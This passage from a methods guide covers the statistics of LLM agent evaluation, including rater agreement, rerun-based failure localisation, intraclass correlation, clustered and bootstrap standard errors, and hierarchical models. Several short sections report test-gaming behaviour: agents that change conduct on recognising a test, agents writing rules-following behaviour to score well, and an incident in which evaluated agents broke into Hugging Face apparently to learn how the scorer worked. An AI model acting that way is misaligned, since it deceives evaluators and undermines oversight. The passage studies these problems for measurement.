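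The number of clusters is partly the analyst's choice. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) grouped 9,191 trajectories from six software-repair agents into three clusters. The silhouette score, a standard measure of how well clusters separate, was higher for two clusters (0.58) than for three (0.49), but they added the third to bring out another kind of behaviour, and they call the result exploratory. One cluster held short runs with few errors, which averaged 21 steps and succeeded 35% of the time. Another held long runs with many errors, which averaged 104 steps and succeeded 7% of the time. The last held short runs made up of very long messages, and 18% of those runs succeeded. Banerjee and Raichura clustered on numbers taken from a model that predicts success, so some difference in success rate between the clusters was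 to be expected.

Whichever method assigns the codes, people should check them. Two readers can label a sample of trajectories separately, without seeing the grades. Since even guessing readers agree sometimes, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers label 50 runs of the lamp task. Both choose A for 27 runs and B for 15. They disagree on the other eight, and each reader chooses A for four of them. They therefore agree on 84% of the runs. Each has labelled 62% of the runs as A, so they would agree by chance on 0.62² + 0.38², or 53%, and κ is 0.66. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

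Agreement can be much lower when the codes need interpretation. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, had a language model label 947,383 steps with behaviours such as planning, reasoning and executing. They compared its labels with a human annotator's on 56 steps from eight trajectories, and κ was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The model applied the planning label to 22 of these steps and the human applied it to 11.

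Coding errors make the routes' success rates look closer than they are. If a coder mislabels 10% of the lamp runs on each route, regardless of the outcome, the runs labelled A succeed 89% of the time and those labelled B 26%. The apparent share of the variance in outcomes due to the route falls from 66% to 42%.

Once the codes are reliable, they can be used to estimate each route's frequency and success rate, and the intervals from earlier apply to both. Suppose the shop's ten runs include six on route A, all successful, and four on route B, one of them successful. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two success rates are 61% to 100% and 5% to 70%, so ten runs are too few to rule out that the routes have the same success rate. If 100 runs matched the true proportions exactly, the intervals would be 86% to 98% and 7% to 29%, and the interval for route A's share of runs would be 50% to 69%.

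### Consistency within a task

Evaluators often want one number for how differently an agent behaves from run to run. As well as Yagubyan's similarity scores, there is *recursive semantic divergence*, from Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*. It compares two runs turn by turn. A language model judges whether the two actions at each turn are equivalent (a distance of 0), contradictory (1) or neither (0.5). The divergence is the expected total of these distances, with later turns counting for less:

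U = E[d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …]

Here dₜ is the distance at turn t, and Abichandani and colleagues set γ to 0.8. They also trained a small network to predict U from the conversation so far, so they can compute a score at any turn without new runs.

The measure compares actions by position and doesn't realign them. Abichandani and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a hotel and then a flight in one run, and reverses the order in another. Both runs end with the same confirmation, but the first two turns count as contradictions. With γ = 0.8, the divergence is 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8, out of a possible 2.44 for three turns. An evaluator who cares only about the final bookings would consider these runs the same.

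The score also depends on the judge. Abichandani and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which agreed with four other large language models on 95% to 98% of sampled pairs of actions, but with DeBERTa, a smaller model built for comparing sentences, on only 41.6%. They think DeBERTa handles tool calls badly. A manual check supports GPT-4.1's judgments, which matched human labels on 29 of 30 pairs.

Training agents to reduce the predicted divergence lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's measured divergence from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of everyday tool use, but barely changed it on τ²-bench. Consistency is not a measure of quality, because an agent can become more consistent by failing more often. This happened in one τ²-bench task, where the agent's average progress over eight runs fell from 0.375 to 0.125 while the standard deviation of its progress fell from 0.518 to 0.354.

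### Habits that carry over between tasks

An agent might repeat itself on one task and approach the next quite differently. To measure consistency across tasks, Banerjee and Raichura described each trajectory by 12 numbers, such as its length, its error rate and the share of steps spent editing, and trained a program to predict success from them. For each run, they then calculated how much each number had raised or lowered the prediction. Two runs are similar if the same numbers push their predictions in the same direction. The score is an average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.

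| Agent's model | Success rate | Similarity across all runs | Similarity on the same task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | 0.766 | 0.564 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 0.814 | too few tasks |
| Llama 405B | 26% | 0.071 | 0.348 |
| Llama 70B | 17% | 0.065 | 0.305 |
| Llama 8B | 15% | 0.086 | 0.319 |

GPT-4o and the largest Llama model succeed about equally often, but their scores across tasks differ by a factor of more than ten. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that the Llama agents behave fairly similarly when they retry a task but have no stable strategy across tasks.

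That conclusion depends heavily on how the runs were represented. When the 12 numbers were put on a common scale and compared directly, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the gap between the Llama agents and the others disappeared. The program that predicts success is also fairly weak. Given one successful and one failed run, it ranks the successful one higher about 69% of the time. All three Llama agents shared a harness, which may account for some of the gap. The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also odd, because runs of the same task should resemble each other at least as much as runs of different tasks do. Its same-task figure covers only the 60 tasks with three or more attempts, which may not be typical.

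Zhao and colleagues looked for lasting habits on a larger scale. Their sample of 27,803 trajectories, drawn from 345,667 published ones, covered 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 types of task. They estimated and removed the average effects of task and harness, then tested 318 features of the coded actions and the agent's choice of words. They kept the 79 that were stable within a task, carried over between tasks and differed between models. They reduced these to six traits using *factor analysis*, a method for describing many correlated measurements with a few underlying dimensions. A "planful" model, for example, states a plan at almost every step. More planful models tended to succeed more often (correlation 0.38).

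The cut-offs for keeping a feature are conventions. Raising the required correlation between tasks from 0.3 to 0.4 would remove 8 of the 31 action features. To test the traits' stability, Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out a different type of task each time. The two traits based on actions appeared in every repeat, but the analysis again found exactly four language traits in only six.

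Every repeat used the same labels from the same language model, so this test can't detect bias in the labelling. Random errors would largely average out over thousands of trajectories. But if the labeller mislabels one model's writing style as planning, that model will look planful on every task. The low human agreement on planning and reasoning makes this a real possibility, because the two action traits depend mainly on those labels.

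### Finding where the outcome is decided

Suppose the agent took route B in most of the failed lamp runs. The route may have caused the failures, or something else may have caused both the choice of route and the failures. For instance, a curt customer might lead the agent to skip the rules and might also leave out a detail it needs to get the refund right.

Reruns can separate these explanations. As in the milestone method, the evaluator starts several new runs from partway through a trajectory, restoring the conversation and the simulated customer as well as the records. The pass rate of these runs estimates V, the chance of success from that point on. V before an action is the average of V after each possible action, weighted by how likely the agent is to take it. In the lamp task, V is 0.63 while the agent is choosing its route, 0.95 after it reads the rules and 0.15 after it issues a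 refund without reading them. The hasty refund therefore lowers the chance of success by 48 percentage points.

Twenty reruns on each side of that action would estimate the drop with a standard error of about 13 points, enough to detect it. Measuring a drop from 60% to 50% to within 10 points would take about 190 reruns on each side. To test whether the route causes the failures, the evaluator can take runs that followed route B, go back to just before the refund, insert the rules lookup and let the agent continue. If about 95% now pass, the missing lookup explains the failures. If most still fail, the cause is the customer or something earlier in the run. Reruns could also show whether the failed Django repair described earlier was already bound to fail at token 94, where the two runs first differed.

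In AgentWorld, Agarwal and colleagues save the state at each intermediate point that a task requires and start eight new runs from each. With no attack on the system, the lowest chance of success they estimate is 0.375, or three successes in eight runs. They take this as a sign of brittleness, but the 95% Wilson interval is 14% to 69%. Picking the lowest of several estimates also exaggerates the problem. If the true chance were 60% at each of five points, the lowest of the five estimates would be 0.375 or less about 61% of the time.

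*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) located the decisive step in 47 failed coding runs. This step typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. Reads made up 81% of the decisive steps, little more than their 75% share of all steps. Only 6% of the decisive steps were edits, but judges who read the trajectories placed 31% of their labels on edits. A mistaken idea is easiest to see once it is in the code, even if the agent formed it earlier.

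A step limit can distort such results, because a rerun from a late point may have too few steps left to recover. In four of ten trajectories, giving each rerun the full step allowance moved the decisive step later by more than three steps. Evaluators should therefore report whether reruns get the full allowance or only the steps remaining.

Reruns also show how much correcting a step would help the agent, which many labelling schemes don't measure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), for example, defines the critical error as the earliest step where a correct action would have turned failure into success, assuming that the rest of the run then went correctly. By that definition, a step can be critical even if the agent would nearly always have made another fatal mistake later. Reruns account for these later mistakes because the agent itself continues the run after the correction.

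### Inferring aims from actions

A route describes what an agent does, and several aims can produce the same route. An agent that reads the rules before every refund may be trying to follow them, or it may be trying to score well on a test that it expects to check for this. Bayes' rule shows what the actions can add:

odds after the runs = odds before × P(actions | aim 1) / P(actions | aim 2)

If both aims would lead the agent to read the rules in 90% of runs, the last ratio is 1 for every run, and even a thousand runs would leave the odds unchanged. The evaluator needs a variant in which the aims lead to different actions, such as one whose prompt states that the agent isn't scored on whether it reads the rules. Suppose an agent that wants to follow the rules would still read them 90% of the time, and one that wants a high score would read them only 30% of the time. Five lookups in five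 runs would then multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. This result depends on the accuracy of the two assumed rates, and the method can't identify an aim that the evaluator hasn't listed.

In the grid game, behaviour that looks like pursuit of a goal may have a simpler explanation. The prompt never asked the models to save steps, but on the smallest grid GPT-5 mini averaged 23 steps and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 43. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that some models partly inferred this unstated goal. However, they averaged steps over successful games only, and GPT-5 mini won 34% of its games compared with 50% for Gemini 3 Pro. If GPT-5 mini won mainly the easy games, its average would be low even if it wasn't trying to save steps. This explanation works less well on the largest grid, where GPT-5 mini won slightly more often than GPT-5.2 and used half as many steps. Even there, a tendency to explore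 little would fit the data as well as an attempt to save steps.

The reason an agent writes down for an action may not be the cause of that action. To test this, the evaluator can delete or change the stated reason, rerun the agent from that point and count how often it still takes the same action. If the rate hardly changes, the stated reason had little effect by itself. Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI said in September 2026, for example, that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

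Asking a model about itself does not replace analyzing its trajectories. Zhao and colleagues compared their six traits with models' answers to a human personality questionnaire. Planfulness correlated at only 0.12 with self-reported conscientiousness, and no pair that should have matched had a statistically significant correlation.

Investigators face the same difficulty after real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning and reported in August that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Either motive could lead to a break-in, so investigators have to infer the motive from what the agents wrote and what they did with their access. METR was right to say "seemed", because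 such an inference is uncertain.

### When the agent recognises a test

Everything so far assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it would in use. But its policy depends on everything it has seen, which can include signs of a test, such as an email address ending in "example.com" or a customer who never makes a typing error. If the agent reads the rules more often when it notices such signs, its runs correctly estimate θ for the test but overestimate θ for real customers, and more runs of the same test can't reveal the difference.

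An evaluator can look for the effect by removing the signs and comparing how often the agent takes each route. Suppose it takes route A in 60 of 100 ordinary test runs and in 40 of 100 runs with realistic names, addresses and messages. The difference of 20 points has a standard error of about 7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the two routes keep their success rates of 95% and 15%, the agent's success probability without the signs is

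0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.47

instead of 0.63. The new names and messages might also have changed how hard the task is, so the evaluator should check each route's success rate again. If the frequencies had stayed the same, that would have been reassuring only about the signs the evaluator had thought to remove.

The shop can also check records of real conversations. Even if it has no grader for them, it can count how often the agent read the rules before refunding a damaged item and compare that with the rate in the test. A large gap could mean that the agent recognises the test, or that real customers ask for refunds in ways the test leaves out. Either way, the shop should not expect the 63% to hold for real customers.

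## From a set of tasks to the population of tasks

Customers will bring the shop many requests that are not among its 40 test tasks. If someone else had written the tasks, the agent's score would probably have differed from 63%, even with unlimited runs. An interval for the success rate on the task population therefore has to allow for chance in the choice of tasks as well as in the runs.

### Two sources of variance

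Suppose the M tasks in a test are independent random draws from the task population, and the agent attempts each one n times. Let μ be the mean of θ over the population. The pass rate pᵢ on task i differs from μ by

pᵢ − μ = (θᵢ − μ) + (pᵢ − θᵢ)

The first bracket is the amount by which the task is easier or harder than average, and its variance is τ². The second is execution noise. On a task with success probability θ, the average of n runs has variance θ(1 − θ)/n, so over the whole population the noise has variance E[θ(1 − θ)]/n. This noise averages zero on every task, easy or hard, so the two brackets are uncorrelated and their variances add. Averaging over M independent tasks then divides the total by M:

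variance of the mean pass rate = τ²/M + E[θ(1 − θ)]/(Mn)

More runs per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

To apply this to the shop, start with the variance of its 40 pass rates, which is 0.133 (dividing by 39, as is usual when the mean comes from the same data). Part of that is execution noise. On each task, p(1 − p) × 10/9 is an unbiased estimate of θ(1 − θ), and it averages 0.114 over the 40 tasks. With ten runs per task, the noise in a pass rate has a tenth of that variance, or 0.011. This leaves τ² = 0.133 − 0.011 = 0.122. The standard error for the population is

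√(0.122/40 + 0.114/400) = 0.058

For the benchmark itself, the tasks are fixed and only the second term counts, which gives √(0.114/400) = 0.017. (The figure of 1.6 points given earlier left out the factor of 10/9.) Here are both results beside a common shortcut, which treats the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks:

| What the standard error describes | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
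| Mean over these 40 tasks | 1.7 points | 59.7% to 66.3% |
| Mean over the task population | 5.8 points | 51.7% to 74.3% |
| Neither (400 runs treated as 400 tasks) | 2.4 points | 58.3% to 67.7% |

The shortcut is √(0.63 × 0.37/400). It is too large for the benchmark because it counts differences between tasks as noise, although a repeat of the benchmark would use the same tasks. It is too small for the population because the shop sampled only 40 tasks, not 400.

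Milletarì and Kundu show the size of the error in a simulation of 20 tasks, with 20 runs of each and success probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The mean pass rate was 0.4825. Its standard error was 0.073 by the two-level formula and 0.025 by the shortcut, about a third as large. When they added more runs of the same tasks, the shortcut's standard error kept falling, while the correct standard error levelled off because there were still only 20 tasks.

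The same gap appears in real benchmark results. Qwen3.8-27B had a mean pass rate of 53.4% on the 104 travel-booking tasks in Thinkingbox, with a standard error of 3.3 points. With 20 runs per task, treating all the runs as independent would have given a standard error of 1.1 points.

### Dividing 400 runs between tasks and repeats

The formula also shows how the shop could have spent its 400 runs, assuming that new tasks would resemble the ones it has:

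| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error for the population |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 200 | 2 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.9 points |
| 40 | 10 | 5.8 points |
| 20 | 20 | 8.0 points |

The top row matches the shortcut because the shortcut assumes 400 tasks with one run each. Even unlimited runs of the same 40 tasks would leave a standard error of 5.5 points.

Miller calculates how much repeats help when θ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. For a fixed number of tasks, running each task twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and running it four times halves it, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. The shop's tasks differ more in θ, so repeats help less. Two runs per task would reduce the variance by 24%, and unlimited runs by 48%.

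Lowering the temperature doesn't remove this limit. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. The execution noise disappears, but τ² triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one run per question stays the same, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

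If only the population mean matters and new tasks cost nothing, the best design is therefore to run as many tasks as possible once. But someone has to write each task, prepare its records and check its grader. Suppose that costs as much as c runs. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when the number of runs per task is

n = √(c × E[θ(1 − θ)] / τ²)

With c = 20, this gives about four runs per task. The shop's 40 tasks with ten runs each would have cost as much as 1,200 runs. The same money would buy 50 tasks with four runs each, for a standard error of 5.5 points, or 57 tasks with one run each, for a standard error of 6.4 points. Single runs are the worst of the three designs because the shop would pay for each task and then learn very little about it.

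Repeats are also the only way to learn about individual tasks. If the shop ran 400 tasks once each, the exact interval for the success rate of any task that passed would be 2.5% to 100%. The shop could not estimate pass^5, find the requests that succeed only sometimes, or separate τ² from execution noise. It could combine the two designs by running many tasks once or twice and then giving extra runs to the tasks it wants to repair or rely on. To estimate the population mean, it should then average within each task first, so the tasks with extra runs don't count for more.

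### Checking that the runs are independent

The formula assumes that, once the tasks are fixed, the result on one doesn't affect the result on another. The shop can test this with the data it already has. If it ran the tasks in ten sweeps, it has ten whole-benchmark scores. With independent runs, those scores should have a standard deviation of

√(0.114/40) = 0.053

or about 5.3 points. An outage during one sweep would lower many results together and make the scores vary more than that. Ten scores give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so anything from about 3 to 8 points would be unsurprising. A value of 12 would be a reason to look at the logs.

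The check can miss some faults. For example, if a cache replays the first run of every task, all ten sweeps get the same score, so the observed spread is zero. Each task also passes either every time or never, so the estimated execution noise is zero and the expected spread matches the observed one.

### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variance in single-run results that comes from differences between tasks:

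ICC = τ² / (τ² + E[θ(1 − θ)])

For the shop, the ICC is 0.122 / (0.122 + 0.114), or about 0.52. This is also the correlation between two runs of the same randomly chosen task. If the ICC were 0, the shop would learn as much about the population mean from repeating a task as from running a new one, and if it were 1, the shop would learn nothing more from the repeat.

Dividing the number of runs by the *design effect*, 1 + (n − 1) × ICC, gives the number of tasks that would be equally informative if each were run once. The shop's design effect is about 5.6, so its 400 runs give as much information as about 71 tasks run once each.

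The penalty can be much larger. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) compared two ways of giving a model the same code-review comments. Seven models each attempted 36 tasks 13 times with each form of feedback, which made 468 pairs of runs per model. For one model, the difference in correctness between paired runs had an ICC of 0.95 and a design effect of 12.4, so its 468 pairs gave about as much information as 38 independent pairs, hardly more than the 36 tasks. Lamberti first analysed the runs as if they were independent but later replaced those tests with comparisons of task averages.

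In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose that evaluators report the ICC beside every score. They ran two agents with web search 64 times on each of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. The last column below can be calculated from the two before it.

| GAIA level | Agent's model | Success rate | ICC | Variance between tasks | Variance within tasks |
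|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.100 | 0.08 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.185 | 0.05 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.119 | 0.06 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.187 | 0.06 |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.160 | 0.09 |

On level 3, GPT-4o's results varied less from run to run than GPT-5's, because GPT-4o nearly always failed. Its ICC was still lower, at 0.304 against 0.629, because almost every question was too hard for it, which left little difference between questions. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret a higher ICC as more consistent behaviour and take this gap as evidence that GPT-5 is the steadier agent, but GPT-5's within-task variance was higher.

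They also advise developers to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. By that rule, the shop should distrust a change that made its agent succeed 95% of the time on every task, because the ICC would fall to zero. The ICC is useful for deciding how to divide runs between tasks and repeats, but the within-task variance or pass^k measures consistency better.

ICC estimates from few runs can be too high. For GPT-4o on level 3, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend at least 32 runs for complex tasks, partly because of this drift. But they calculate the between-task variance from the observed averages without subtracting the execution noise in them. With eight runs, that omission alone would raise an ICC of 0.30 to about 0.35, close to the 0.34 they report. Subtracting the noise, as in the shop's calculation, removes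 most of the drift.

Their paper also gives both formulas for the standard error, one that pools all the runs and one that separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. The published intervals match the second. On FRAMES, which tests answering questions using several documents, GPT-5 scored 77.3% over 50 questions with 64 runs each, and the reported interval is 68.9% to 85.8%. Pooling the 3,200 runs would have given 75.9% to 78.8%.

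### Tasks that come in groups

Tasks can resemble one another as well. A benchmark may ask 16 questions about one passage, or the shop may have written a refund task for a lamp and copied it for a vase. An agent that misunderstands the lamp task will probably misunderstand the vase task too, so the pair gives less information than two independent tasks would.

A *clustered standard error* allows for this. Miller's formula starts with the square of the ordinary standard error and adds

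(1/M²) × Σ (pᵢ − p̄)(pⱼ − p̄)

where p̄ is the overall mean and the sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks in the same group. If tasks in a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Suppose the shop's 40 tasks come from 20 templates, each used twice, and both tasks from each template had the same number of successes. Clustering by template then raises the standard error from 5.8 points to 8.1. Miller measured the effect of clustering on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. It almost doubled on MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics questions in several languages, but rose by only 10% on the reading test RACE-H.

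The same formula handles repeated runs if we treat each task as a group of runs. For the shop's 400 runs, it gives 5.7 points, which differs from 5.8 only because of a small-sample correction. The formula tends to understate the error when there are few groups, such as five or ten.

Groups of tasks can themselves be a sample, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that the two-level calculation can be extended from tasks to lines of business. Thinkingbox covers five lines, and Qwen3.8-27B's mean pass rates in them range from 45.7% to 64.0%. If only those five lines are of interest, their average of about 52% has a standard error of 1.5 points. If they represent other lines of business too, the sample size is five lines and the standard error is 3.3 points. With so few lines, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from about 43% to 61%. Adding more tasks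 within the same five lines would hardly narrow this interval.

### Resampling tasks

The *bootstrap* estimates a standard error by simulation. The evaluator draws a new set of data from the observed data, with replacement, recalculates the score and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the scores estimates the standard error. What the evaluator draws depends on the target:

- Keeping all 40 tasks and redrawing the ten runs within each gives about 1.6 points, a standard error for the fixed benchmark.
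- Redrawing 40 whole tasks, each with all its runs, gives about 5.7 points, a standard error for the population.
- The two-stage bootstrap redraws tasks and then redraws runs within each chosen task. It gives about 5.9 points.

The two-stage version resembles how the data arose, but it slightly overstates the error because the observed pass rates already contain execution noise and the second stage adds some of it again. The excess is largest with two runs per task, where it would be about 8% for tasks like the shop's. Lamberti redraws only whole tasks, separately within six ranges of file size, so that every simulated set has the same mix of short and long files.

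Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, since the formula gives the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities with no convenient formula, such as the mean pass^5 over tasks or the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

Neither the formula nor the bootstrap can account for failures that don't appear in a small set of tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 95% of the population's tasks and always fails on the rest. A sample of 40 tasks has a 13% chance of including none that the agent fails. In that case, the agent passes every run, and both methods give a standard error of zero.

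Bowyer and colleagues advise against normal intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. For a population mean, the data points are the tasks, so the shop has only 40, however many times it repeats them. The problem is less severe here because the agent's average success rate is middling. Replacing 1.96 with 2.02, the value for 40 tasks, widens the interval only from ±11.3 to ±11.7 points. The shop would need a different method for an agent that passes nearly every task.

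### Hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model*, also called a multilevel or mixed model, describes the runs and the tasks together. A simple version for the shop is

successes on task i ~ Binomial(10, θᵢ)

log(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) = a + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ Normal(0, s²)

The left side of the second line is the log-odds of success, which can take any value while θ stays between 0 and 1. The parameter a is the log-odds on a typical task, uᵢ is how much easier or harder task i is than a typical task, and s measures how much tasks differ. Fitting the model estimates all of these together. The model can also include terms for the kind of request, the harness or the language model.

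The main benefit is *partial pooling*, which moves each task's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the task has few runs. A simplified version of the calculation shows the effect. The weight on the task's own pass rate is

w = τ² / (τ² + E[θ(1 − θ)]/n)

and the rest goes to the overall mean. With ten runs, w is 0.91, so a task with no successes gets an estimate of 5% instead of 0. With one run, w is 0.52, the same as the ICC. A single failure then gives an estimate of about 30%, and a single success about 82%. These estimates are closer to the truth on average than 0% and 100%, but for any truly impossible task they are too high.

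In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) provide software, developed mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, for fitting such models. It uses Bayesian estimation, so the evaluator also specifies a prior for a and s. A low score on one reasoning benchmark can then inform the estimate for another. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the software especially for agent evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where runs are expensive and ordinary tests are unreliable. With so few data points, however, the prior can strongly influence the estimate, and they acknowledge that choosing it involves judgment. An evaluator should try several reasonable priors and report whether the conclusion changes.

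A posterior distribution is also useful for decisions about thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues ask why a score of 25.1% should raise an alarm when 24.9% does not. Suppose the shop will release its agent only if the population mean is above 60%. With an estimate of 63%, a standard error of 5.8 points and a flat prior, the probability that the mean exceeds 60% is about 70%. With the shortcut's standard error of 2.4 points, it would have been 89%.

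Bayesian estimation is optional. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* fits hierarchical models to results from 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the hierarchical model gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, though the fitted model can be used to check them.

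The same analysis separates differences in difficulty between questions from inconsistency in the answers to each question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two parts of the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered individual table questions more consistently than individual argument questions, but their success varied more across the table questions. A developer would want to find the few bad table questions, but would learn more from repeated runs on the arguments.

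*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes another statistics package, which uses conventional methods, but agrees that Bayesian methods have advantages in small studies. One advantage is that people already tend to misread confidence intervals as credible intervals.

Hierarchical models can also fail on agent data. Lamberti considered a logistic model like the one above for correctness, but in 81.9% of the combinations of model, task and form of feedback, either every run was correct or none was. For a task with 13 successes in 13 runs, considered on its own, the fit keeps improving as the estimated log-odds rise, so there is no finite best estimate. This problem is called *separation*. Lamberti reports a linear model of the success probability instead, but its assumptions about errors also fail. Lamberti therefore bases the conclusions on permutation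 tests of task averages, which need neither model.

Such data are common for strong agents. On Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 runs or none on 68% of tasks. A prior that makes extreme log-odds unlikely would keep the estimates finite, but for those tasks the prior would largely determine how close the estimated success rates came to 0 or 1. The bell curve for uᵢ may also be wrong if most tasks have success rates near 0 or 1. One can check this by simulating results from the fitted model and comparing the number of tasks with all successes or none to the number observed.

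### METR's curve over task length

METR's time horizon comes from a model that uses one measured feature of each task, the time t that a skilled person needs for it. METR fits a logistic curve to an agent's results, which can be written as

log(θ / (1 − θ)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

When t equals h, the right side is zero and θ is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope β is how much the log-odds drop each time the task length doubles. METR's finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons corresponds to a β of about 0.5 to 0.7.

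The curve lets tasks of every length contribute to a single estimate. METR computes an interval for that estimate with a three-stage bootstrap, which resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within families, and then runs, so the interval is meant to cover the choice of tasks as well as chance in the runs.

For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The ends differ by a factor of more than six because few of METR's tasks are that long. The table shows what each end would imply if β were 0.6:

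| Length of task for a person | Success rate if h = 8.5 hours | Success rate if h = 55 hours |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 86% | 97% |
| 8 hours | 51% | 84% |
| 32 hours | 24% | 62% |

Results on 32-hour tasks would separate the two possibilities best. But with ten such tasks and one run of each, the pass rate would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Adding many one-hour tasks wouldn't make up for the shortage, because β is also unknown. A 97% success rate on one-hour tasks implies a horizon of 55 hours if β is 0.6 but 17 hours if β is 0.85. The estimate then depends on extending the curve past most of the data, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its later estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol have the same weakness, and they also depend on how cheating is counted.

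Running the existing long tasks more times would reduce execution noise but would not add any long tasks. METR needs new ones, which are expensive because skilled people may have to spend days on each to measure how long it takes.

### Are the tasks a sample at all?

We have assumed since the first formula that tasks are random draws from a population, but people usually choose them by hand. Critics can therefore argue that τ²/M describes sampling that never happened, and that the resulting interval is about an imaginary population.

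An evaluator can accept the objection and draw conclusions only about the benchmark. The shop would then report 63% with a standard error of 1.7 points. That doesn't answer the shop's question about new customers, and readers will probably generalise from the score anyway.

Lamberti defines the population by the procedure that produced the tasks. Templates generated the 36 tasks, each a script in the programming language R with planted errors, so the population is every script those templates could generate. Lamberti compares this with studies of language, where researchers test people on some words and want conclusions about words in general. Defining the population this way makes the claim precise but narrow, since it doesn't extend to real software projects. Tasks from closely related templates may still not be independent.

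The standard error can also indicate how much the score would change if the same authors wrote another set of tasks in the same way. Assuming random sampling may make it too large for this purpose. Suppose the shop's authors deliberately wrote 20 simple requests and 20 complicated ones, with mean success rates of 83% and 43%. A second set would have the same balance, so the difference in success rate between the two kinds adds nothing to the error. Excluding that difference removes 0.04 from τ² and reduces the standard error from 5.8 to 4.8 points.

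The standard error also depends on the size of the population. If the shop handles only 60 distinct requests, all equally common, and drew its 40 at random from them, the test covers two thirds of the population. Only a third of the τ²/M term then remains, and the standard error falls to 3.6 points. Testing all 60 would remove the term, because the benchmark would be the whole population.

None of these calculations corrects for a biased selection of tasks. If the shop had decided that the ten tasks its agent always passed were too easy and discarded them, the score would have been 152 successes in 300 runs, or 51%. A standard error calculated from the remaining 30 tasks would not account for the bias from leaving out the easy ones.

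The shop can meet the objection by drawing tasks at random from its records of real requests. Common requests are then more likely to be selected, so a simple average estimates the success rate customers would see. To include more requests that are rare or costly, the shop can draw extra ones and give each less weight in the average. The shop must still judge the correct outcome when turning a request into a task, and it should count the requests it drops because nobody can write a clear test for them. If those tend to be the hardest ones, the average will be too high. The records also describe past requests, and customers may ask for different things once an agent is answering them.

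## Task variation that the test set hides

Each test task fixes details that vary between real requests. Suppose requests to refund a faulty kettle come in ten equally common variants. In some, the customer forgets the order number, and in others, the order contains two kettles. If the agent always solves seven of the variants and never solves the other three, its success rate on kettle refunds is 70%.

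If the shop's test contains only one of these variants and runs it 20 times, the result will be 20 of 20 or 0 of 20. The 95% Wilson interval is then 84% to 100% or 0% to 16%, and neither contains 70%. Both intervals are correct for the variant tested, and more runs would only narrow them toward 100% or 0%. Running each variant once would have revealed the 70% with half as many runs.

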